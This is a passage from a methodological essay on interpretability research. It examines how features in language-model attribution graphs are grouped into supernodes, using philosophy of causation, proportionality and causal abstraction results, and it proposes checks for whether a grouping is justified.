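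But a voting machine is separate from the votes, so someone could tamper with it and leave them alone. A supernode's count only describes its members, so a model that lets a researcher set G to 0 while all eleven features stay active allows an impossible intervention. The machine is more like a later feature that reads the group's combined output. That feature can be a cause in its own right, and a researcher can ablate it separately.

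The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds, but it also limits what we can claim for the group, which has no power that its members lack. The token would have lost if the count had been five or lower, so a but-for statement is true of the group, though none is true of any single feature. Anyone who knew the eleven values and the threshold could have worked this out without mentioning a group.

### From voters to features

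Only Albantakis and colleagues discuss neural networks. They treat the threshold unit as one of the simplest models of a neuron, and they ask which parts of a board position caused the Go program AlphaGo to choose a move. The other verdicts concern people, so applying them to features takes some care.

If officials count votes in order and declare a winner as soon as one candidate has enough, the later votes come too late to cause the result. Where the result waits for the full count, Nick follows Alvin Goldman in treating the votes as simultaneous. A transformer likewise scores the tokens only after the last layer has written to the residual stream, so a Texas feature in layer 4 does not preempt one in layer 20, at least in their direct effects on the answer.

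Voters can also change sides, which features cannot do in the same way. In Halpern's example, candidate A beats candidate B 17–2. Under the updated version, adding a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, makes B's two supporters causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, the score would have been 9–2–8, and a B supporter who also switched to C would have produced a tie. Under the modified version, B's supporters are not causes, and the tipping sets are the groups of eight A voters. Switching off a feature that promotes "Houston" withdraws support from Houston without giving it to a third city, so the updated version's odd result shouldn't arise unless the feature also suppresses other answers.

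Abstentions are more troublesome. According to Swanson, Jonathan Livengood has shown that several definitions, including the updated Halpern–Pearl version, make every abstention a cause of the winner's victory in a simple majority vote. Nick welcomes a similar result because it allows us to hold non-voters responsible. For features, it would be a nuisance, because nearly all the features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and many of them would have promoted a different answer if active. Attribution graphs avoid the problem by leaving out inactive features, so here too the choice of variables determines what can be a cause.

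The most important difference between features and voters is that features react to one another. A voter who stays home does not usually make anyone else vote, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do more when researchers ablate the ordinary ones. This resembles a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

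Researchers can run this test on a model by freezing the backup parts at their original activity before ablating the main part. If the answer changes, the redundancy came from a backup, and the ablated part was a cause by itself. In the eleven-feature vote, freezing the other features would make no difference, because they are already contributing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with an ordinary ablation, because the answer stays the same in both.

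Chains of features raise a related problem. Suppose one feature activates a second, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing the first removes both, so the modified version counts the first as a cause. The second is not even part of a cause, because removing the first is enough to change the answer. Beckers recounts an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour to a case with this structure, in which a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a shooting. The modified version counts only the leader as a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable.

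Features are not morally responsible for anything, so the objection is much weaker here, as are the parts of Schaffer's and Swanson's arguments that rely on praise and blame. The modified version's result is even convenient for a researcher who wants to know where to intervene, since changing the first feature is enough. A researcher who wants to know which features carried the signal to the output would still want the second one included, and Beckers's definition includes it.

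## What justifies one grouping over another

Neither the removal test nor theories of actual causation determine which features a researcher should group. If one grouping is correct and not merely convenient, something else has to make it so. Philosophers of science have worked on the closely related problem of how detailed the description of a cause should be.

### Specific enough and no more

In an example from Stephen Yablo (1992), a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. "Because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since any other red would have done. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it is specific enough to produce the effect and no more specific than that. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact definition, which has two parts:

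- If a more general version of the cause had occurred without the cause itself, the effect would not have occurred.
- If the cause had occurred without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have occurred.

"Red" passes both parts. "Scarlet" fails the first, because a red target of another shade would also have made the pigeon peck.

For the Dallas prompt, suppose the Texas group has six features, each either on or off, and the model answers "Austin" if at least four are on. We can call this condition "Texas". The model would still have answered "Austin" if a different four Texas features had been on, but not if it had represented another southern state, such as Louisiana. "Texas" is therefore proportional to the answer. "Southern state" is too general because it includes Louisiana, and "these six features are on" is too specific because four would have been enough.

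A single Texas feature is part of the group, not a more specific version of it, so Yablo's definition doesn't directly apply. But Woodward's reformulation does, because it covers any true causal claims about the same effect. Other things being equal, the better claim is the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on. With all six features on, switching one off doesn't change the answer. It would do so only if exactly three of the others were on, so a claim about that feature alone leaves out most of what the answer depends on. On this view, the claim about scarlet is also true but incomplete.

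### When finer detail stops mattering

Woodward's second idea is *conditional irrelevance*. Detailed variables may affect an outcome, but they are conditionally irrelevant if they make no further difference once the coarse variable is fixed. For example, the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas affect its behaviour, but given the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost all further variation in them leaves its large-scale behaviour unchanged. Conditional irrelevance is close to the consistency condition for coarse variables, applied to one chosen effect.

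It also helps with the eleven-feature vote. Take three candidates for the coarse variable:

| Coarse variable | Does anything else matter once its value is fixed? |
|---|---|
| Count of six chosen features | Yes. At a count of 3, the token wins only if at least three of the other five are on |
| Count of all eleven | No |
| Count of the eleven plus a hundred irrelevant features | Yes. A count of 6 could mean six real contributors or none |

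A weighted sum could make the last candidate work by giving the irrelevant features a weight of zero, but those features would then have no effect on the group's value. The six-feature group can pass if the other five features never vary. With those five always on, the token wins whenever at least one of the six is on. A group can therefore look complete on one prompt because the contributors it omits happen to stay constant there.

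In the Texas example, the capital depends on how many of the six Texas features are on, but not on which ones. Knowing only that a southern state is active isn't enough, because the capital depends on which state it is. Real features have unequal weights and feed different downstream components, so a real group will probably meet the condition only approximately. Woodward allows the condition to hold with rare exceptions, or only within a certain range of values. *Autonomy generalised* develops the same idea, allowing some lower-level details to matter while others don't.

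Whether any good coarse variable exists depends on the system. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that nobody has to model quarks to model a bulldozer. They call a case where every microscopic detail matters "model chaos". Every detail of a network could matter for some outputs, in which case no grouping of its features would be correct for those outputs.

### Objections to favouring coarse variables

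Woodward discusses an objection by Shapiro and Sober (2012) to treating proportionality as a requirement for causation. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. X = 3 is then more specific than necessary, but it would be absurd to deny that it caused Y = 6. In the vote, the token wins with either seven or eleven active features, so under a strict proportionality requirement G = 11 would not count as a cause.

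Woodward accepts the point and drops the demand that different values of the cause produce different effects. Proportionality then permits the coarse variable but no longer requires it, because a list of every shade of colour, with a rule stating which shades make the pigeon peck, does as well as "red". Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced that this concession is necessary, and regards the coarse description as more economical.

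Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism has no way to favour moderately coarse variables. Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. It allows almost anything with two possible values to be a variable, including one whose only values are scarlet and cyan. A pigeon trained to peck at red objects pecks at scarlet but not cyan, so this variable matches the pecking perfectly, and an earlier version of Woodward's rule gives no reason to prefer "red".

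The usual swapping experiment has the same structure. It compares one detailed state, which gives "Austin", with another, which gives "Sacramento". A variable whose only values are those two detailed states would fit the result as well as one whose values are "Texas" and "California".

Requiring a variable to cover every possible cause leads to the opposite problem. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled it or stimulated its brain. The most complete variable would be "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which barely explains why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. The equivalent supernode would contain anything that could make the model output "Austin".

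Franklin-Hall argues that also requiring stability, meaning that a relationship holds under many background conditions, would not exclude such variables. A researcher can write the conditions into the variable ("a red target in good light, or food with enough air circulating"), which makes the relationship as stable as possible but the variable even less useful. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need an extra limit on variables, which could be metaphysical, such as a requirement that variables track natural properties, or pragmatic, such as Campbell's preference for variables that people can manipulate.

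Woodward's revised rule favours "red" over the scarlet–cyan variable because "red" also covers the other colours. Applying this rule to supernodes means testing more than two states. Woodward also argues against lumping a red target and tickling into one variable, because an experimenter can set them in any combination and block one route without blocking the other. For example, a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, and a lumped variable cannot represent that difference. Blanchard adds that an explanation should identify which changes would have altered the outcome, which an overly general explanation does badly.

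Taken literally, though, Woodward's reply would also rule out supernodes, because a researcher can set every Texas feature separately. The part of his reply about routes is more useful. If all six features act through the same later features, blocking those blocks the effects of all six, and little is lost by combining them. The two look-alike features for green should stay apart because one acts through colour names and the other through hex codes. The direct path from Dallas to Austin should stay out of the Texas group for the same reason. Texas features in different layers probably share only some routes, so the case for grouping them is a matter of degree.

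Franklin-Hall also objects that detailed explanations answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Woodward replies that only explanations someone can give should count, and nobody can derive the stock market from particle physics. This reply is weaker for language models, because researchers have the complete low-level model and can run almost any intervention on it. They can still make the more modest claim that the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one where conditional irrelevance holds.

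### Criteria for choosing variables

In a 2016 paper, Woodward defends several criteria for choosing variables, because the choice can affect what researchers conclude about what causes what. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* attributes to Woodward and others the criterion that interventions on a variable should be well defined, which rules out total cholesterol. Researchers should also be able to set separate variables independently, which they can't do with overlapping groups such as "blue" and "square". Proportionality and stability are further reasons to prefer one variable to another. Stability matters more for feature families than for supernodes, since a family is supposed to play the same role on many prompts.

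Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, give another way to detect a bad variable. In an ordinary causal model, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else, a principle called *composition*. They suggest that apparent failures of this principle arise when abstract variables leave out details that matter. If the Texas group's total is already 10, setting it to 10 with a different mix of features should give the same answer. A different answer would mean that the total leaves out something relevant about the mix.

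### Different questions and fitted answers

All these criteria depend on the effect the researcher wants to explain. Suppose the prompt asks whether Dallas is in the North or the South. "Southern state" is now proportional to the answer "South", while "Texas" is too specific, because Louisiana would lead to the same answer. Woodward acknowledges that this makes explanation relative to the investigator's interests, and considers this unavoidable in any theory of explanation.

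This kind of relativity is harmless because, although the researcher chooses the question, the network's connections determine which groupings pass. So it is not a problem in itself that Ameisen and colleagues choose groups to suit the claim they are making about a mechanism, or that Patel and colleagues tell their language model to set the level of detail relative to the prompt.

The number of clusters is harder to justify. ADAG sets it by hand for each set of prompts. This is harmless if the conclusions hold for other reasonable numbers, but description scores are unlikely to identify the right one. Without its final review, Patel and colleagues' pipeline produced 11.1 groups per graph instead of 8.3, yet both detection scores fell by only 1.1 percentage points.

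Relativity becomes harmful when a researcher fits the groups to a result that is already known. There is plenty of room to do so, since twenty features can form non-overlapping groups in about 52 trillion ways. Suppose a researcher tries twenty groupings, each with a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

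Similar groupings would give correlated results, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 5 percent. Choosing the steering strength or the patched layers after seeing the result has a similar effect.

Readers can't tell from a finished diagram which kind of relativity produced it, because the groups suit the claim in both cases. The deciding factor is whether the researcher chose the groups before seeing the results. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. For that purpose, researchers can regroup features freely, as long as a separate experiment tests the resulting hypothesis.

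### Evidence that many groupings fit

Even an honest researcher may find that several groupings pass, partly because the features themselves are not fixed. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down further). They found that the features from sparse autoencoders don't meet this standard. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

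The features in larger dictionaries were not atomic. Leask and colleagues broke 49,152 features down into combinations of 2,304 parts, with about four parts per feature. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the features' directions, so the features are not just sums of these parts. Still, Leask and colleagues found no sign of a dictionary size at which the units stop changing. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* defends a similar approach for science in general, justifying variables by the limits of the available data and modelling techniques.

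A second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to search its possible explanations almost exhaustively.

In one study, researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of a network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, although they compute XOR in different ways.

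As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That offers some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but a result from six neurons may not hold for billions of parameters. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

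Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction. If the map from a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different internal states and that every possible output is reachable from some internal state.

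Roughly speaking, if the network's internal state preserves the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Sutter and colleagues experimented on language models with random, untrained weights, using the task of choosing "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. With complicated maps, these models reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task.

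A supernode is a much simpler map than an unrestricted one, usually just a list of features and their combined activity, so the proof doesn't show that supernodes are trivial. But a researcher who can choose any members, weights, layers and strengths has some of the freedom that makes the unrestricted version trivial.

### Narrowing the choice

The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. The triviality result doesn't arise if the map must be linear, meaning it can only form weighted sums. But networks seem to encode some information non-linearly, so the restriction could exclude real structure, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough either, since Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR experiments that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

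Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is a more promising way to justify a grouping. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed. If a simple grouping works on a trained model and fails on an untrained one, training probably produced the structure the grouping describes.

Another remedy is to test whether the grouping predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to choose it. Groups that a researcher has adjusted to turn Texas into California should also work for Ohio. This test catches groups tuned to a few results, but it wouldn't eliminate the 159 XOR mappings, which already predict every intervention on their own variables. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, closer to the full definition of causal abstraction, that also requires researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out. Disturbing the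 omitted parts can then separate explanations that otherwise look equally good.

Fixing the groups before testing them, as Lindsey and colleagues did, doesn't help if two researchers fix different groups in advance and both pass.

In that situation, it may be reasonable to accept both. Some philosophers hold that an explanation only has to support prediction and control, and the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions. Redundancy also makes some disagreements harmless. In the eleven-feature vote, the count G explains why any set of at least six features can produce the win alone. Méloux and colleagues would call explanations based on two different sets incompatible because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but neither explanation leads to a false conclusion. The human and automatic groups for Dallas, which steered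 about equally well despite their very different sizes, may be a similar case. The conflict is more serious when two groupings predict different results for the same intervention, and a researcher can then carry out the intervention to see which is right.

### Checks a grouping can fail

1. **Stated effect.** The researcher names the output and the prompts that the group should explain before forming it.
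2. **Same value, different mix.** Changing the members while keeping the group's value fixed leaves the effect unchanged.
3. **Omitted features.** With the group's value fixed, varying the features that the diagram treats as irrelevant also leaves the effect unchanged.
4. **Level of detail.** Merging the group with its neighbours ("southern states") makes predictions worse, and splitting it doesn't make them much better.
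5. **New interventions.** With the members, strengths and layers already fixed, the group predicts the results of interventions that the researcher has not yet tried.
6. **Untrained network.** The same procedure, with the same freedom to adjust the groups, fails on a copy of the model with random weights.

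## What a grouping hides

A grouping can pass all six checks and still leave out information a researcher would want. Some loss is inevitable because a group replaces many values with one, but an extra number or plot beside the group would usually restore what is missing.

### Different steps under one label

Addition is useful for finding features that share a label but have different functions, because researchers can test each feature on every problem of a given size. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses what Ameisen and colleagues call *lookup-table features* and *sum features*. One lookup-table feature is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. One sum feature is active whenever the total ends in 5. Both are active on 36 + 59, but only the sum feature is active on 37 + 58. Of the 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, an ideal version of this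 lookup-table feature would be active on 100, and an ideal version of this sum feature would be active on 1,000, including those 100.

The two kinds of feature also belong to different stages of the calculation. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let p(a, b) be the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold on the problem a + b. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, each number makes its own separate contribution, so

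p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If a feature for "the sum is 5" added one contribution from each input number and was active when the total was positive, it would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those would also be positive, and the feature would wrongly be active there. The model therefore needs lookup-table features as a step between the input numbers and a general sum feature. If a researcher put both kinds of feature in one box labelled "ends in 5", the diagram would show a single step where the model needs two.

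The two kinds also respond differently to interventions. Inhibiting the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, while inhibiting the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

Sum features and lookup-table features are easy to confuse in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a lookup-table feature for a sum feature because of what came after it in the example passages. The difference is obvious in plots of each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, where sum features appear as diagonal lines and lookup-table features as a grid of points. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features for approximate size at different levels of precision. Sometimes a feature seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the data.

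Nobody can draw such a plot for harmful requests. The researchers suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features at different depths with specialised roles. They have some support for this, because their general "harmful requests" features receive input from features for specific kinds of harm, but nobody knows how many further steps the "harmful request" label hides.

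Automatic labels have done worse on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. The model classified 65 percent of the names as referring to surface tokens, such as particular digits or plus signs, and 29 percent as referring to the output of some number. Only 12 names, less than 1 percent, referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Some names, such as "year digits" and "digits and currency", had little to do with arithmetic.

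This result may be partly due to the model studied, Gemma-2 2B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. The graph for 114 + 405 therefore explains only the first digit of 519, which doesn't depend on the last digits of the two numbers. But the model still has to combine the hundreds somehow, and the labels don't show how. The pipeline describes features mainly from example passages, the same evidence that misled the human researchers.

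A measure of spread would show when a group's members differ. *ADAG* averages the members' attribution profiles before a language model describes them. Suppose one member gets all its input from "Dallas" and another gets all its input from "capital". Their average is half and half, as it would be if both drew equally on both words. The standard deviation of the "Dallas" share is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. ADAG's silhouette scores measure something similar for a set of clusters, but someone reading a single box needs the spread for that box.

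### Chains and feedback

A cross-layer transcoder can remove steps from the graph before a researcher groups anything. For the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output has a length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The chain of Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph shrinks to features in layer 1 in the cross-layer graph.

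The shorter graph is easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break a chain and stop the researcher from tracing it further back. But only the longer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer version misrepresents its mechanism.

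A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose an early Copenhagen feature, C₁, has an activity of 1, and three later features depend on it as follows:

D₁ = 0.6 × C₁ = 0.6

C₂ = 0.5 × C₁ + 0.5 × D₁ = 0.8

D₂ = 0.5 × D₁ + 0.5 × C₂ = 0.7

If we merge the two Copenhagen features into one node and the two Denmark features into another, with an arrow from Copenhagen to Denmark, the simpler graph implies that suppressing Denmark has no effect on Copenhagen. In the full graph, however, setting D₁ to zero lowers C₂ from 0.8 to 0.5.

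Hand-made supernodes can hide the same feedback, but a researcher can always expand the two supernodes and inspect the connections between their members. When the merging happens during the transcoder's training, there are no separate members to inspect. The best remedy is to publish a graph from per-layer transcoders beside the cross-layer one, as Ameisen and colleagues do for their sample prompts, including this one.

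The longer graph isn't necessarily correct, however. When the researchers disturbed the original model and both simplified versions, the simplified versions predicted the direction of the changes about equally well. The per-layer version had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries its errors then grew slightly faster. The feedback between Copenhagen and Denmark is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the model. Researchers could test it by suppressing the early Denmark features and measuring the later Copenhagen ones.

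### Members that cancel out

The two groups below have the same total effect on the score for "Austin":

| Group | Effects of its four members | Net effect | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, +0.1, 0, 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | +5, +3, −4.8, −3 | +0.2 | 15.8 |

In a diagram, both groups would look like weak supporters of the answer. Steering the whole group doesn't distinguish them either. If the effects add up, then for either group, reversing the sign of every member lowers the score by 0.4, and multiplying every member by ten raises it by 1.8. But removing only the two suppressing members of group B raises the score by 7.8.

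Group B is also likely to behave erratically from one prompt to the next. If its suppressing members are half as active on another prompt, its net effect rises from 0.2 to 4.1, although its supporting members haven't changed. A researcher might conclude that the concept matters on the second prompt and not on the first. (Shifts in the mix of members can also make a coarse variable look confounded.)

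Real supernodes can contain features with opposing effects. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for the Michael Jordan prompt, the "say a sport" supernode includes a feature labelled "don't say a popular sport". The label suggests that this feature opposes at least some of what the other members promote. The researchers prefer to group features whose effects have the same sign, but only as a general rule.

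Reporting the positive and negative effects separately would solve most of this problem. It would take no new experiments, because the edges in an attribution graph already have signs. *ADAG* comes closest, since it reports how often members of the same cluster oppose each other, but it counts a pair only if they do so on every output. Suppose one member adds 5 to "Austin" and 0.1 to "Texas", while another subtracts 4.8 from "Austin" and adds 0.1 to "Texas". They nearly cancel on the answer, "Austin", but *ADAG* would not count them because they both add to "Texas".

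### How many members the answer needs

In the toy case, all eleven features are active and the token needs six of them to win. If it needed all eleven, the diagram would be the same, with one active box and an arrow to the answer, and zeroing the whole group would still change the answer. But removing any single feature would then change the answer, whereas in the toy case any five can be removed without changing it.

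A third group has the same total of 11 and a threshold of 6, but one member contributes 6 and the other ten contribute 0.5 each. The table shows the chance that the answer survives when a researcher removes members at random.

| Members removed | Equal members, threshold 6 | Equal members, threshold 11 | One dominant member, threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 73% |
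| 5 | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Each column is a *leave-some-out curve*. The first drops sharply, which is typical when members contribute equally and enough of them must remain to produce the answer. The third declines steadily because the answer stays the same exactly when the dominant member is left in. That group would be more accurately described as one important feature with ten minor ones.

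Trying different steering strengths recovers only part of this information. If the researcher scales every member by the same factor, the answer changes once the factor falls below 6/11 (about 0.55) for the first and third groups, and at any factor below 1 for the second. The strength at which the answer changes therefore shows how much more support the group provides than the answer needs, but not how that support is divided among its members.

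Drawing the curve takes little compute. A group of eleven has 2,046 subsets that leave out some members but not all, but 30 random removals of each size would estimate each point with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. These estimates would include any compensation by the rest of the model, so a researcher who wanted to measure the group's effect alone would have to freeze the other features at their original values.

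Published experiments give parts of such curves. Oskin removed contributors one after another, strongest first, until the answer changed, which tests only one possible order of removal. Shilov and colleagues measured the two ends of the curve by removing any one of their six neurons and then all six. Birardi and Paulo amplified features instead of removing them, starting with a few of the features for the founder of Facebook and then using the full set. Ameisen and colleagues typically change every member of a supernode at once, which gives only the last point on the curve.

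### Side effects of steering

Some features in a group also respond to things the group's label doesn't cover. Besides the "synergy" feature, the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that responds to both Jordan and the Old West. Another responds to "Jordan" and "conditioner", especially after the word "air".

At normal strength, these other meanings may do little, because later features stay inactive when their input is below a threshold. Suppose a later feature for business jargon needs an input of 5 to become active, and the "synergy" feature supplies 1. If a researcher multiplies the whole Michael Jordan group by ten, the "synergy" feature supplies 10 and activates the jargon feature, even though the experiment would still be labeled "Michael Jordan × 10".

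Large groups have an advantage here because their members' unrelated meanings tend not to reinforce one another. Suppose each member contributes one unit in a shared direction and one unit in its own direction, with all these directions at right angles. Four members contribute 4 units of shared content and √4 = 2 units of unrelated content, while a hundred members contribute 100 and 10. A group can therefore have a cleaner effect than any of its members, although a high enough steering strength could still push the unrelated content past some threshold.

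Steering may also act through connections that ordinary text never uses. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their addition graphs, measured their connections to other features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the strongest positive connections, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together in a larger sample. The other connections have no effect in normal use, but steering a group to many times its usual activity could turn on the features at the other end.

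The usual check for side effects covers only other groups in the diagram. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the approximate size of 36 and 59, the last-digit path was unaffected, as expected from the graph. That is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but a feature like "synergy" would have side effects outside the diagram, which this check would miss. To detect them, a researcher could list the features outside the diagram that changed most, or apply the same steering to unrelated text.

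Patel and colleagues try to prevent part of the problem when they form the groups. Their Dallas graph contains a feature for "capital" in the financial sense. They instruct the pipeline to keep the wrong sense of a word in a separate group marked "general". This helps when a feature has only the wrong meaning, but not when it has both.

### Absent and inhibited features

Sometimes an answer depends on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are off. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so these are missing from the graph and from any grouping of its nodes.

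Ameisen and colleagues found relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher can then add these features to the graph. This works well, but the researcher has to know which contrast to try, and the dictionary contains tens of millions of inactive features.

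They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Redundancy would limit this search just as it limits single-feature ablation. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of the question and −1 from each of six known-entity features, and is active only when its total is above zero. Its total is −3. Removing one known-entity feature raises the total only to −2, and a researcher would have to remove four to activate the "can't answer" feature. Ablating the whole known-entity group would activate it in one step, so supernodes could help researchers find what a graph leaves out.

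Feature families based on co-activation also miss suppression, because a feature is never active at the same time as one it always suppresses. Listing the features that each group keeps inactive would fill this gap, but researchers have so far done this only for particular cases, such as known and unknown names.

### Whether the same group acted twice

Researchers often want to say that the same mechanism produced two answers, which is difficult when supernodes from different prompts share few members. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. In the experiment with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", one feature in the smallest dictionary (300,000 features) was active on six of the prompts. In the largest dictionary (30 million features), almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

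The simplest measure of membership overlap is the number of features in both groups divided by the number in either. If one group contains F₁ to F₄ and another contains F₃ to F₆, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. It also makes sense to weight the features by their effects, because if F₃ and F₄ supply 80 percent of the effect on both prompts, the mechanism is mostly the same despite the low overlap.

Low overlap doesn't prove that two groups work differently. The automatic and human-made groups that Birardi and Paulo compared for the Dallas prompt steered about equally well, although their sizes differ so much that the overlap must be under 5 percent. Both groups came from one prompt, but the same could be true of groups from different prompts. Researchers need to compare the groups' effects as well as their members.

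In Birardi and Paulo's larger set of swaps, whether it worked best to change the city, the state, the capital or some combination depended mainly on the target state, and the same choice often worked for many source states. This suggests that a group from one prompt can have a fairly stable effect on others. It doesn't show that the model itself uses that group on those prompts, because the researchers activated the features artificially.

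*ADAG* avoids having to match groups by forming one set of clusters for a whole collection of prompts. Each cluster has a fixed list of members, but the circuit-tracing step may drop some of them on any given prompt. If a "Texas" cluster has ten neurons, and eight matter on one prompt and the other two on another, the shared label is weak evidence that both prompts use the same mechanism. Publishing the list of important members for each prompt would reveal such differences.

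Supernode diagrams don't usually show membership overlap, although anyone with two graphs from the same dictionary can calculate it in seconds. Graphs from different dictionaries share no features, so the only option is to compare what the groups do.
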